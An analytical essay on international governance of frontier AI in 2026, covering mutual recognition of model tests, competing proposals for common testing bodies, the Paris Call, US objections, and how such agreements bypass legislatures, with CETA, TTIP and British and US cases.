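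The weakest premise of *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, is that the threat of losing market access would persuade the countries that matter most to join. The paper suggests that a few major players could begin the scheme and draw in the rest. That is plausible if the United States is one of the founders. If it isn't, the founders would have to ban goods made with American AI, including products whose software their own companies had written with American coding assistants. Few governments would do that to their own economies, so the threat would be unlikely to persuade the United States.

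The fight against money laundering gives this doubt some support. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put the country on the list. Listing depends on more than one rating, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But a certifying body for AI would face much the same problem in judging its largest member.

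Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a product's software came from an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that one important country leaving could lead others to leave. Belfield instead proposes making access to advanced chips the reward for certification. That is easier to enforce, since many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, but it gives most of the power to the countries where those companies are based.

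A ban might be more credible if certified countries refused uncertified models only in hospitals, power grids and government offices, where buyers can demand documents about the model. Certification still wouldn't guarantee that any particular test was sound. The FAA was one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when it approved the flawed 737 MAX.

### When everyone accepts a flawed test

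Recognition brings savings, but it also spreads mistakes. If nine countries accept a tenth's flawed result, the error reaches all of them. Developers may also seek out the most lenient evaluator, since its approval counts as much as any other's. The 1998 agreement limited this danger by requiring foreign laboratories to apply the importing side's rules, a protection that equivalence lacks.

Countries could keep some independent checking without repeating every test. If each of the nine recognising countries picked one in five foreign results at random and retested the model, each model would have 1.8 extra tests on average instead of nine. The chance that at least one country would retest a given model is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent.

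A retest can miss the flaw too. If each retest has a 70 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that a given country both retests and finds the flaw is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. The chance that at least one of the nine finds it is 1 − 0.86⁹, or about 74 per cent. This assumes that the countries use different methods and make independent errors.

Governments would also need a current list of which of their approvals relied on which test. A country that learned of a faulty grading program could then suspend the affected approvals the same day and warn other countries. Otherwise, people would go on using the models while each government worked out which ones to recheck.

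## Why have governments not created a common testing body?

Even if governments accepted each other's test results, each would still depend on whichever evaluator ran the test. A common testing body would test a model once for all its members. No such body existed in early December 2026, although France, Canada and Britain had spent the autumn promoting joint institutions or agreements. The US government opposes new international bodies for AI, and most of the leading developers are American. Other governments could create a body without the United States, but it might have few unreleased models to test.

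### France's high-level group

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, made the proposal closest to a testing body. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relays a Politico Europe report, French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff held ministerial meetings in September and October. She told the French Senate she had asked the other G7 countries to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents.

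The public record of the October meeting describes a more modest group. France issued a chair's statement, which doesn't need the other members' approval. The statement mentions a high-level group only as one option for improving coordination (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem, run by digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. The group would connect these channels, especially during a serious, fast-moving incident.

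A group like that could consist entirely of senior officials who have each other's phone numbers. The statement points to the International Network, standards organisations and the OECD for the technical work. The proposal may have shrunk as France looked for support, or the minister and the statement may have emphasised different parts of the same plan.

Some of the countries that want more cooperation may also prefer to build on existing arrangements. 春夏冬 argues that this suits Japan, which launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Under it, developers voluntarily publish reports on how they manage risk, and 31 organisations had done so by October 2026, up from 19 in April 2025. A new institution would reopen the question of who designs and leads it.

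Le Hénanff planned to return to the G7 talks in December. By early that month, neither France nor the United States had announced an agreement. France has little time left, because the US takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

### Canada, Britain and the United Nations

Canada's proposed "global technology stability board" would resemble the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations don't bind its members. On 3 December, the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the world needed to "set something up very quickly", but Karadeglija reports that he wouldn't say directly whether the board was going ahead. Shortly before, the Canadian government had suffered an apparent cyberattack, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

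Britain wants an agreement before it wants an institution. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would rest on four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
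- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could give them some of the benefits of a common testing body without anyone having to create one.

The timetable is slow. The Manchester summit is set for 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait that long to act. He was responding partly to a letter in which AISI told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Even so, the government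 will seek international agreement before introducing AI legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The widest proposal came in September 2026, when the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" raised the idea of a UN institution. Such an institution could include countries outside the G7 and G20, but it would need a source of authority. The UN General Assembly can set up an advisory body without American consent, but it can't order a company or a government to hand over a model. The Security Council can bind governments, although the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A separate treaty could create a stronger organisation, which would bind only the countries that joined.

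| Proposal | Likely members | Main task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's high-level group | G7 countries and the EU | Testing and sharing information, or coordination between officials | US declined to support it; France wanted further talks |
| Canada's stability board | Not announced | Monitoring and recommendations | Minister wouldn't say whether it was confirmed |
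| UN institution | Potentially all UN members | Not settled | An idea in the Call for Control |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | G20 members | Agreement on four guardrails | Planned for November 2027 |

These plans compete to some extent for the attention of the same ministers and the same few experts. Their sponsors could still combine them. For example, AISI's standards could supply the tests, and a Canadian-style board could review how well countries used them. The Egyptian site elbalad.news reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has welcomed the British initiative and offered to work on it with Britain and its G20 partners.

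### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most by video. Their declaration, published by the Élysée as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), contains three sets of commitments.

In the declaration, governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. If they do this, a country with no evaluator of its own could at least compare what others had found. The declaration gives the International Network a role in making results easier to compare, but no new powers.

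Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down any model they control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than rules that apply only from release. Their promise on outside testing is weaker, because they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that had agreed to show its model to American officials first could probably keep to that arrangement without breaking the commitment it made in Paris.

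Signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, though this adds little in a country without such standards.

The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other signs of coming harm. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration comes closest to proposing a common body when it mentions "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". It refers to the Call for Control as part of the groundwork but doesn't take up the idea of a UN institution.

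The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it also sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power. This criticism is fair, but the promise to publish results in one format is specific enough for outsiders to check in a year or two.

### Who signed it

Governments have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine.

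| | On both lists | Only on Canada's list | Only on the Dutch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, UK |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI | None |
| Civil society and research groups | None | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

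Canada's page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain may have joined overnight. Alternatively, Dutch officials may have listed participants in the meeting with Macron as signatories. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan names eight countries whose leaders took part, and together with France they are exactly the nine states on the Dutch list. Stanciuc, writing later on the day the Dutch list appeared, still counted six signatories. It is well established that those six signed, but uncertain whether the other three did.

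The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Germany, Italy and the EU are on neither list, and Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on the Paris lists.

The signatories with the strongest general-purpose models are American, although six of the ten companies on Canada's list are based outside the United States. Some of those six make specialised products, such as tools for generating images or video avatars.

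### The American objections

The Trump administration objects to the purpose of global governance as well as to particular proposals. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that countries should contribute to new breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026) and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

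The objections to France's group were more practical. Le Hénanff said the United States wasn't ready to join a statement with the other six G7 countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official, whom Politico Europe did not name, called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to bring government and industry together on innovation and safe deployment (UA.News).

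The complaint about vagueness has some basis, because the minister's description of the group differed from the chair's statement. The worry about bureaucracy does too, because the G7 already has four channels and most of its members belong to the International Network. But a government with only these objections could have offered a narrower text. The Americans had also taken a general position against new AI oversight bodies before France's autumn meetings. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official as saying that Washington would press G20 members not to establish any.

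Two days later, G20 members agreed on principles for emerging technologies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes policies meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth. Britain will take over a group that can reach consensus on AI when the text favours faster development. The Manchester Compact would be harder to agree on, and the United States could block it by withholding its consent.

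The US administration accepts some cooperation on safety. It agreed to an incident channel with China, joined the discussion in Paris and lets CAISI take part in the International Network. It seems to prefer arrangements that it can shape or leave easily, and it has resisted permanent bodies that would give other governments some authority over American companies.

### How Europe and Canada reply

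The European reply is that the two sides share interests. At the G7 summit in June, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the United States and the EU would have to be strong partners on AI because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. By this reasoning, a weakness in a European bank could hurt an American one, so Americans benefit when Europeans can use the best models safely.

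UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that on 1 December Hungary's technology minister called on the EU to take a common position and start work on an international agreement. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. At the same meeting, Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up in developing such models. Catching up can also help the EU negotiate an agreement, because a region with its own frontier developers has more to offer.

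Von der Leyen makes a similar argument about dependence in CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. She observes that the United States and China restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, and asks for investment where dependence is riskiest. The French developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, plan to build computing infrastructure in Europe for training and running advanced models.

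Canada's reply is mainly that the problem is urgent. Solomon argues that attackers already use AI to find existing weaknesses, and that this has increased the pace and scope of attacks. He says Canada is working with its allies. Neither he nor Carney has publicly explained how the board would work if the United States stayed out.

### China's position

China supports international governance of AI in principle. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI and coordinate rules rather than as a laboratory that would test models before release.

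After Trump and President Xi met in November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, although Bessent had presented a rule on such systems as one of the main results of the trip.

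China's position does differ from the American one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart during the year's AI meetings. But China gives up little by supporting global governance while no organisation is asking to examine its developers' unreleased models. China's law on transferring data to foreign authorities could also make examining them difficult. China's response to a formal proposal to test Chinese and American models on the same terms would be much better evidence of its position than its general statements are.

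### Few countries have the models

The dispute over institutions is partly about access to models. The United States and China host most frontier developers. Britain, France and Canada have important companies or laboratories, but their hospitals, banks and public agencies depend heavily on foreign models, as do those of most other countries. In *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, Li (2026) says that American strategic interests increasingly shape the global rules that AI companies say they want.

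Foreign governments may need access to a model before its release, so their evaluators can test it, and afterward, so their citizens and companies can use it. In June the United States restricted use, and in September it reportedly restricted testing.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Four days later, it announced that it was closing users' access to its most advanced models. The company said the US government had demanded, citing security, that foreigners not have access to the two models, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Allies thus learned that the US government could cut off their access within days of a launch.

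The G7 summit at Évian began that Monday. The leaders promised closer cooperation on AI and discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" outside the United States could access advanced American models. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* also reports that the leaders were still working out the scheme. It would have let countries use the models but not necessarily test them, and Washington would presumably have decided whom to trust.

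Britain's testing body, AISI, became part of the dispute in September. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until a US review was complete. AISI wrote to a parliamentary committee during the dispute, and in October the press reported that the US government had reversed its position.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the account rests on |
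|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Anthropic closes access to its most advanced models | Company announcement |
| 13 June | US government demands that foreigners be kept out | Anthropic's account of the demand |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders promise closer cooperation | Joint statement |
| 15–17 June | Leaders discuss "trusted partners" | News reports from the summit |
| 24 September | White House reportedly asks developers to withhold models from UK testers | Politico's report, relayed by Reuters |
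| Autumn | AISI writes to a parliamentary committee | Official letter |
| October | White House reportedly reverses its position | Press report |

The evidence for the request and its reversal is the weakest in this sequence, because it comes from press reports of private contacts rather than a published order. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with evaluating their models. The offer suggests that AISI still expected to work with developers, but it doesn't show whether AISI was getting access to new American models as early as before.

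The US government could have had a sensible security reason for such a request. Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and repairs take 20 days. If American officials get the model 30 days before release, American hospitals can finish repairs 10 days before the public gets it. Foreign hospitals that hear about the flaw only on release day stay exposed for 20 days. Giving foreign evaluators the model on the same day as American officials would protect both American and foreign hospitals.

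It would also increase the risk of a leak. If each of ten evaluators had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A host government could reduce that risk by sharing the flaw with software makers and foreign cyber agencies but keeping the model to itself. Then the other countries would have to trust its account of what the model could do.

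### When would each side join?

The table below gives invented scores for what a host country and a dependent country might gain or lose by joining each of two kinds of body. A light body only exchanges warnings and develops shared methods, while a full testing body also gets members' models before release. A country joins if its total score is above zero.

| Effect of joining | Host country | Dependent country |
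|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents elsewhere | +2 | +3 |
| Shared staff and methods | +1 | +2 |
| Cost and bureaucracy | −1 | −1 |
| **Total for a light body** | **+2** | **+4** |
| Access to models before release | 0 | +3 |
| Risk that secrets leak | −3 | −1 |
| Loss of head start and bargaining power | −3 | 0 |
| **Total for a full testing body** | **−4** | **+6** |

The dependent country would join either body, but the host would join only the light one, because it can already test its own developers' models and would give up an advantage by sharing them.

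On these numbers, the United States should have accepted a group that only shared information, but it didn't support France's proposal. One explanation is that it can already get most warnings from its own companies, its intelligence partners or the channel with China. If warnings through the body added no value, the host's total for a light body would fall from 2 to 0, and it would have no reason to join.

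The host might also expect a light body to grow into a full one. If the chance of that is *p*, joining is worth 2 × (1 − *p*) − 4 × *p* on average, or 2 − 6*p*, so the host would stay out if it thought the chance was greater than one in three. France's proposal probably did little to ease this fear, since its minister said the group would test models while the chair's statement described coordination. A written limit on the group's tasks might help, though a government that distrusts international bodies may not trust the limit either.

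Dependent countries could offer the host something in return for joining the full testing body. The host needs compensation worth more than 4, and a dependent country would still gain after giving up anything worth less than 6, so a deal is possible. Dependent countries could, for example, accept the body's tests in place of their own, so that American developers would face one test instead of several. Some also control things the host needs. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose most advanced chip-making machines have no substitute. Using access to these machines as leverage would be risky, because Dutch companies and hospitals rely on American technology too.

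The "trusted partners" idea makes collective bargaining harder. If Washington offers each ally access separately, an ally that pushes for a common body may worry about losing its access. Britain has more to lose than most countries because AISI's reputation depends on seeing models early.

A serious attack could make the full body worthwhile for the host. If it raised the value of foreign warnings from 2 to 7, the body would be worth +1 to the host. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But more attacks could also strengthen the argument for keeping powerful models at home, so an incident wouldn't necessarily make Washington more likely to support a common body.

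The United States, as the host, might also undervalue shared staff. It has the most models to test, but the Associated Press puts the American testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain's AISI gets. (The AP calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, almost certainly a new name for CAISI.) American officials could gain a good deal from British expertise, but they can get it through a bilateral agreement without taking on a common body's obligations.

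Dependent countries can pool some of their work without waiting for the United States. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its weights. Several leading Chinese developers release such models, and the International Network used open-weight models in its early exercises. Members of a smaller body could also divide up tests of closed models once those models are released, and put the results in the repository promised in the Paris Call.

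The evaluators would still be testing these models while criminals were learning to use them. They would need the developer's cooperation to warn a hospital before a model's release and, for American models, probably also the US government's acceptance.

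## What is lost when legislators are left out?

Ministers and officials can agree on a shared test, a warning channel or a group like the one France proposed without asking a parliament to vote. The French minister described her proposal at a Senate hearing, but she didn't need the senators' approval to make it. One argument against working this way has four premises:

1. Officials from several governments agree on a common approach.
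2. The approach shapes or fixes each country's own rules.
3. Parliament never voted on it.
4. Later parliaments find it costly to change.

If all four are true, voters can elect a new parliament and still live under a testing rule that no parliament chose. The rule might work well, and so have output legitimacy, but the people it affects would have had no say in it.

### How firmly each kind of agreement ties parliament's hands

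| Premise | Non-binding memorandum | Technical guidance | Binding committee decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials agree abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It shapes or fixes domestic rules | It shapes what evaluators do, seldom the law | Only if a law or regulator relies on it | Yes |
| Parliament never voted on it | Usually true | True of the content | Often true, though parliament may have approved the treaty |
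| Change is costly later | Some loss of access or goodwill | Some, once companies have adapted | Yes, because the other side must agree |

Suppose officials from two countries agree that a model fails if it completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. If they put this in a memorandum, a new parliament in either country can lower the limit by law to 40 per cent of the tasks. The other government may be annoyed and share less information, but it has no legal claim. If a joint committee instead writes the limit into a treaty annex, the new parliament needs the other country's consent to change it. Without that consent, its country must break or leave the treaty, and leaving could mean giving up everything else in the agreement.

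Technical guidance can enter the law less visibly. The EU AI Act requires developers to test with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use international standards and industry best practice. If evaluators publish better methods, a regulator could start to expect developers to use them, which would change developers' duties without a new vote. Legislators chose this flexibility when they passed those laws, but without choosing the methods. The International Network's 2026 guidance is probably too open-ended to change those duties much.

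The argument is therefore strongest for binding committee decisions, and German judges have examined it there in detail.

### The German cases on CETA

About 193,000 people joined four constitutional complaints against CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement, and the Left party's parliamentary group brought a related case. Among other things, they objected to the powers of CETA's joint committee.

In October 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop the government from approving CETA's provisional application, which would put parts of the agreement into force before every member state had ratified it. The judges thought that blocking the agreement could do lasting damage to the reliability of Germany and the EU as negotiating partners. They considered the risks of letting it go ahead smaller, provided the government met three conditions, set out in the Federal Constitutional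 Court's *Applications for a preliminary injunction in the “CETA” proceedings unsuccessful* (2016):

- Provisional application had to cover only matters that indisputably belonged to the EU.
- The committee's decisions had to have sufficient democratic legitimacy until the court gave its final ruling.
- Germany had to be able to end provisional application on its own.

The judges suggested that EU institutions could agree to changes to CETA's annexes in the committee only with the support of every government in the Council. The Council then recorded in its minutes, as statement 19, that the EU's positions in the committee would need "common accord". The Commission also promised not to propose any amendment or binding interpretation of CETA before the court's final ruling. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) also rejected new applications from complainants who said the government hadn't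 met the conditions.

The complainants lost again in the final ruling of February 2022, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) doubted that the committee's changes to the treaty's annexes would have enough democratic legitimacy. It noted that the treaty is ambiguous about whether the two sides must approve those changes, and that Germany has no seat of its own on the committee. Germany can influence the EU's position through the Council, but the Council normally decides by qualified majority, so other governments can outvote it. The court left the question open because statement 19 meant that the committee couldn't act without the German government's consent during provisional application.

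The court required that the German government be able to say no, and accepted a statement in the Council's minutes as sufficient. It didn't require a Bundestag vote on each decision. Foodwatch's *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022) claims that the committee may not decide without the government and the Bundestag, which goes further than the ruling. The Bundestag's influence comes from separate German rules on how the government must inform and consult it about EU business.

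The Bundestag ratified CETA on 1 December 2022 by 559 votes to 110. Bernd Schattner of the opposition AfD objected that the committees could now change the agreement without coming back to parliament (Bundestag, 2022). The governing parties had addressed this concern two days earlier in a motion tabled in committee, the Bundestag's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktionen SPD, BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN und FDP* (2022). They argued that statement 19 still applies after CETA fully enters into force, so the Bundestag can always have its essential interests enforced.

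That reply has a gap, because the motion describes statement 19 as covering decisions on matters that belong to the member states. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that almost everything in a similar agreement with Singapore belonged to the EU alone, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit application directed against the provisional application* (2022) explains. If officials added a common test for AI products to a CETA annex, the Council could probably approve it with 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Even if Germany's minister voted no, as the Bundestag had instructed, the test would still bind Germany.

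After ratification, three German groups filed a new complaint about the committee system and the investment tribunals, according to Agence Europe's *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA*.

### The European Parliament and TTIP

Members of the European Parliament worried about the Regulatory Cooperation Body that the EU had proposed for TTIP, even though it would have had much less formal power. The European Union (2015) wanted transatlantic talks on planned rules to cover EU legislation, the more detailed acts the Commission adopts under it, and US federal statutes.

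The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Environment, Public Health and Food Safety* (2015) raised three objections. First, the draft would give the United States formal rights over the Commission's implementing acts, which the committee said the Parliament couldn't scrutinise at all. Second, American officials could take part in exchanges about member states' national laws. Third, commitments to international cooperation could make it harder for the EU to go beyond the lowest common standard. The committee slightly overstated the Parliament's lack of scrutiny, because the Parliament can tell the Commission that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, although the Commission can still adopt the act.

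In June the trade committee warned in its report (European Parliament, 2015) that any "direct and compulsory application" of the body's recommendations would breach the EU's law-making procedures. It also asked negotiators to ensure that transatlantic cooperation didn't become a required step in adopting EU law. The full Parliament adopted its recommendations on TTIP on 8 July by 436 votes to 241, with 32 abstentions (European Parliament's *Recommendations to the European Commission on the negotiations* (2015)). The recommendations weren't binding (IISD's *European Parliament supports TTIP, but rejects current ISDS model*), but the Commission would have needed the Parliament's consent to the finished agreement.

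The Commission had said all along that the body wouldn't be able to make laws, so the dispute was mostly about influence before the Commission made a proposal. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws. If American regulators had persuaded it to drop a compulsory test from a draft, members of the Parliament could have restored the test by amendment, if they knew about it. But if the Commission had dropped the whole draft, they would have had nothing to amend. Nobody can say how often either would have happened, because the two sides never concluded TTIP.

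### Memoranda that parliament doesn't see

National evaluators work together mainly through non-binding texts, such as the memorandum that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024. Neither government can take the other to court for breaking a promise in it. British officials show that a text is a memorandum by writing that "participants" "will" do something, where in a treaty they would write that "parties" "shall" do it.

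British treaty scrutiny doesn't cover these texts. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons objects, the government has to give its reasons and wait another 21 days, and the Commons can object again. But the Act covers only agreements that are binding under international law, and it excludes decisions made under a treaty unless they amend it. Parliament might therefore see a testing committee's change to a treaty annex, but it would not see the committee's decision to replace the test under an existing annex.

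Britain's asylum arrangement with Rwanda shows how much leaving legislators out can matter. The two governments first made it in a memorandum in April 2022, so Parliament had no formal role. A House of Lords committee complained that the government should have used a treaty for an agreement that so seriously affected people's rights. After the Supreme Court found the policy unlawful in 2023, ministers did sign a treaty, and in January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 that the government shouldn't ratify it until the promised safeguards were working. The Lords couldn't block ratification, but ministers had to defend the details in public.

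A memorandum about sharing test methods has little direct effect on people's rights. It matters more if the government relies on a partner's tests instead of its own, because Parliament may assume that a British evaluator has checked a model when none has. In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI acknowledged that it hadn't had access to Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1, according to Mint. Such a letter helps MPs ask questions, but they had little legal power to use. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which might give AISI more leverage than any memorandum.

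The US Congress hears about more of these agreements. Since 2023, the State Department has had to report every month to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees on important non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. It must normally publish the texts within 120 days after they take effect. A non-binding instrument counts as important if it could have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of one of those committees asks for it in writing. The new incident channel with China would very likely qualify if the two governments put its terms in writing. A memorandum on grading software might not, unless one of those committee members asked for it.

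The reporting rule excludes non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so it might not cover warnings exchanged under a Five Eyes intelligence arrangement. Even when an instrument is reported, Congress has no vote on it and usually learns of it after it starts.

### The Code of Practice

The European Parliament approved the AI Act but did not vote on the Code of Practice. The Act lets the AI Office and the AI Board judge whether a code is adequate, and in August 2025 the Commission and the Board confirmed that the Code was. The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU through an implementing act, which also needs no vote in Parliament.

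The Parliament can veto a change to the compute threshold but not the Code, which sets out the risks developers must always analyse. If the Commission wants to change the threshold by delegated act, for example from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting within three months.

In March 2025, several members who had negotiated the Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They thought it undemocratic for a code to narrow a law that legislators had agreed on. The final Code still requires a full analysis in every case for only four named risks. Its drafters could reply that these are the most severe risks and that the Act provided for a code because legislators hadn't settled the detail. But deciding whether to prioritise cyberattacks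 or discrimination is a political judgement as well as a technical one.

Uuk reports that in November 2026 two members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the Code in full. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for officials who can check them. Legislators can thus come to defend a text they had no vote on, particularly if the alternative is weaker or slower.

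### American states

CAISI represents the whole United States in the International Network, so federal officials could agree with other members on test methods that suit neither California's legislature nor New York's.

A binding agreement signed by the president might override state law even without a vote in Congress, though a memorandum between evaluators wouldn't. In 1999 California required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The president then made agreements with Germany and other countries that favoured voluntary settlement. In *Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the California law by five votes to four, although the agreements didn't explicitly override state law. The court was stricter in *Medellín* (2008), holding that the president couldn't use a memorandum to make Texas courts carry out an international judgment. An executive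 agreement on AI testing could therefore override SB 53, but it's uncertain whether the courts would allow it.

States can also cooperate with foreign governments directly, and California's legislature has shown how to control such cooperation. A 2012 law allowed the state to link its carbon market with a foreign one only if the governor first found, among other things, that the partner's rules were at least as strict. California linked its market with Québec's in 2014. The federal government sued over the link in 2019 and lost in the trial court. A similar law could let California accept Canadian safety tests while its legislature kept control of the minimum standard.

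### Three replies

Defenders of cooperation between officials say that parliaments have to delegate technical matters. Few legislators could choose a prompt for a hacking test, and they already leave comparable choices to medicines and aviation regulators. This argument is persuasive for file formats and grading software, but weaker for the number of attempts a model gets, which can decide whether the model passes. When a parliament delegates to a domestic regulator, it can usually repeal the law, and courts can check whether the regulator stayed within it. An official who makes the same choice in a joint international committee may escape both controls.

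Speed and secrecy are better reasons to leave legislators out of some decisions. A government shouldn't have to wait for a parliamentary debate before telling another that an AI agent is inside a hospital's network. But secrecy doesn't require hiding the arrangement itself from parliament. In October 2022, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights by failing to send it a draft plan for an EU naval operation as early as possible (*Federal Government should have notified Parliament as early as possible*, 2022). If a government can share a military plan with parliament, it can probably share the terms of a testing agreement while keeping the dangerous test questions to itself.

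The most general reply to concerns about leaving legislators out is that parliaments can still legislate. For memoranda, this is largely true in Britain, where Parliament can pass whatever testing law it likes. The European Parliament, however, has to wait for the Commission to propose a law. Any parliament also needs to know that an agreement exists before it can overrule it, and a binding agreement is harder to overrule.

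Leaving legislators out can weaken a government's own negotiating position. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that a negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament will reject this" may get better terms. Legislators can also make cooperation easier, as Congress did for American drug inspectors.

### Remedies that parliaments have tried

**Negotiating mandates.** Danish ministers take their position on important EU matters to a parliamentary committee, and can go ahead if no majority opposes it. This gives legislators influence before the Council decides. The committee can meet confidentially, and a minister can return for a new mandate if the negotiations change course. The system works partly because Danish governments often lack a majority and have to listen. A government with a large majority might treat the meeting as a formality. For frontier testing, a mandate could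 set the lowest pass mark the minister may accept and leave the choice of test tasks to evaluators.

If the Bundestag declares that an EU proposal affects its essential interests, the German government must tell the Council that it has a parliamentary reserve and seek agreement with the Bundestag before the final decision. The government can still depart from the Bundestag's view for important reasons of foreign or European policy. So that the Bundestag could use this procedure for CETA, the governing parties' motion asked the government to say what majority each proposed position needs, whether statement 19 applies and whether the committee would be amending the agreement. The requests were small, but without the answers, members couldn't tell which of many technical papers deserved their attention.

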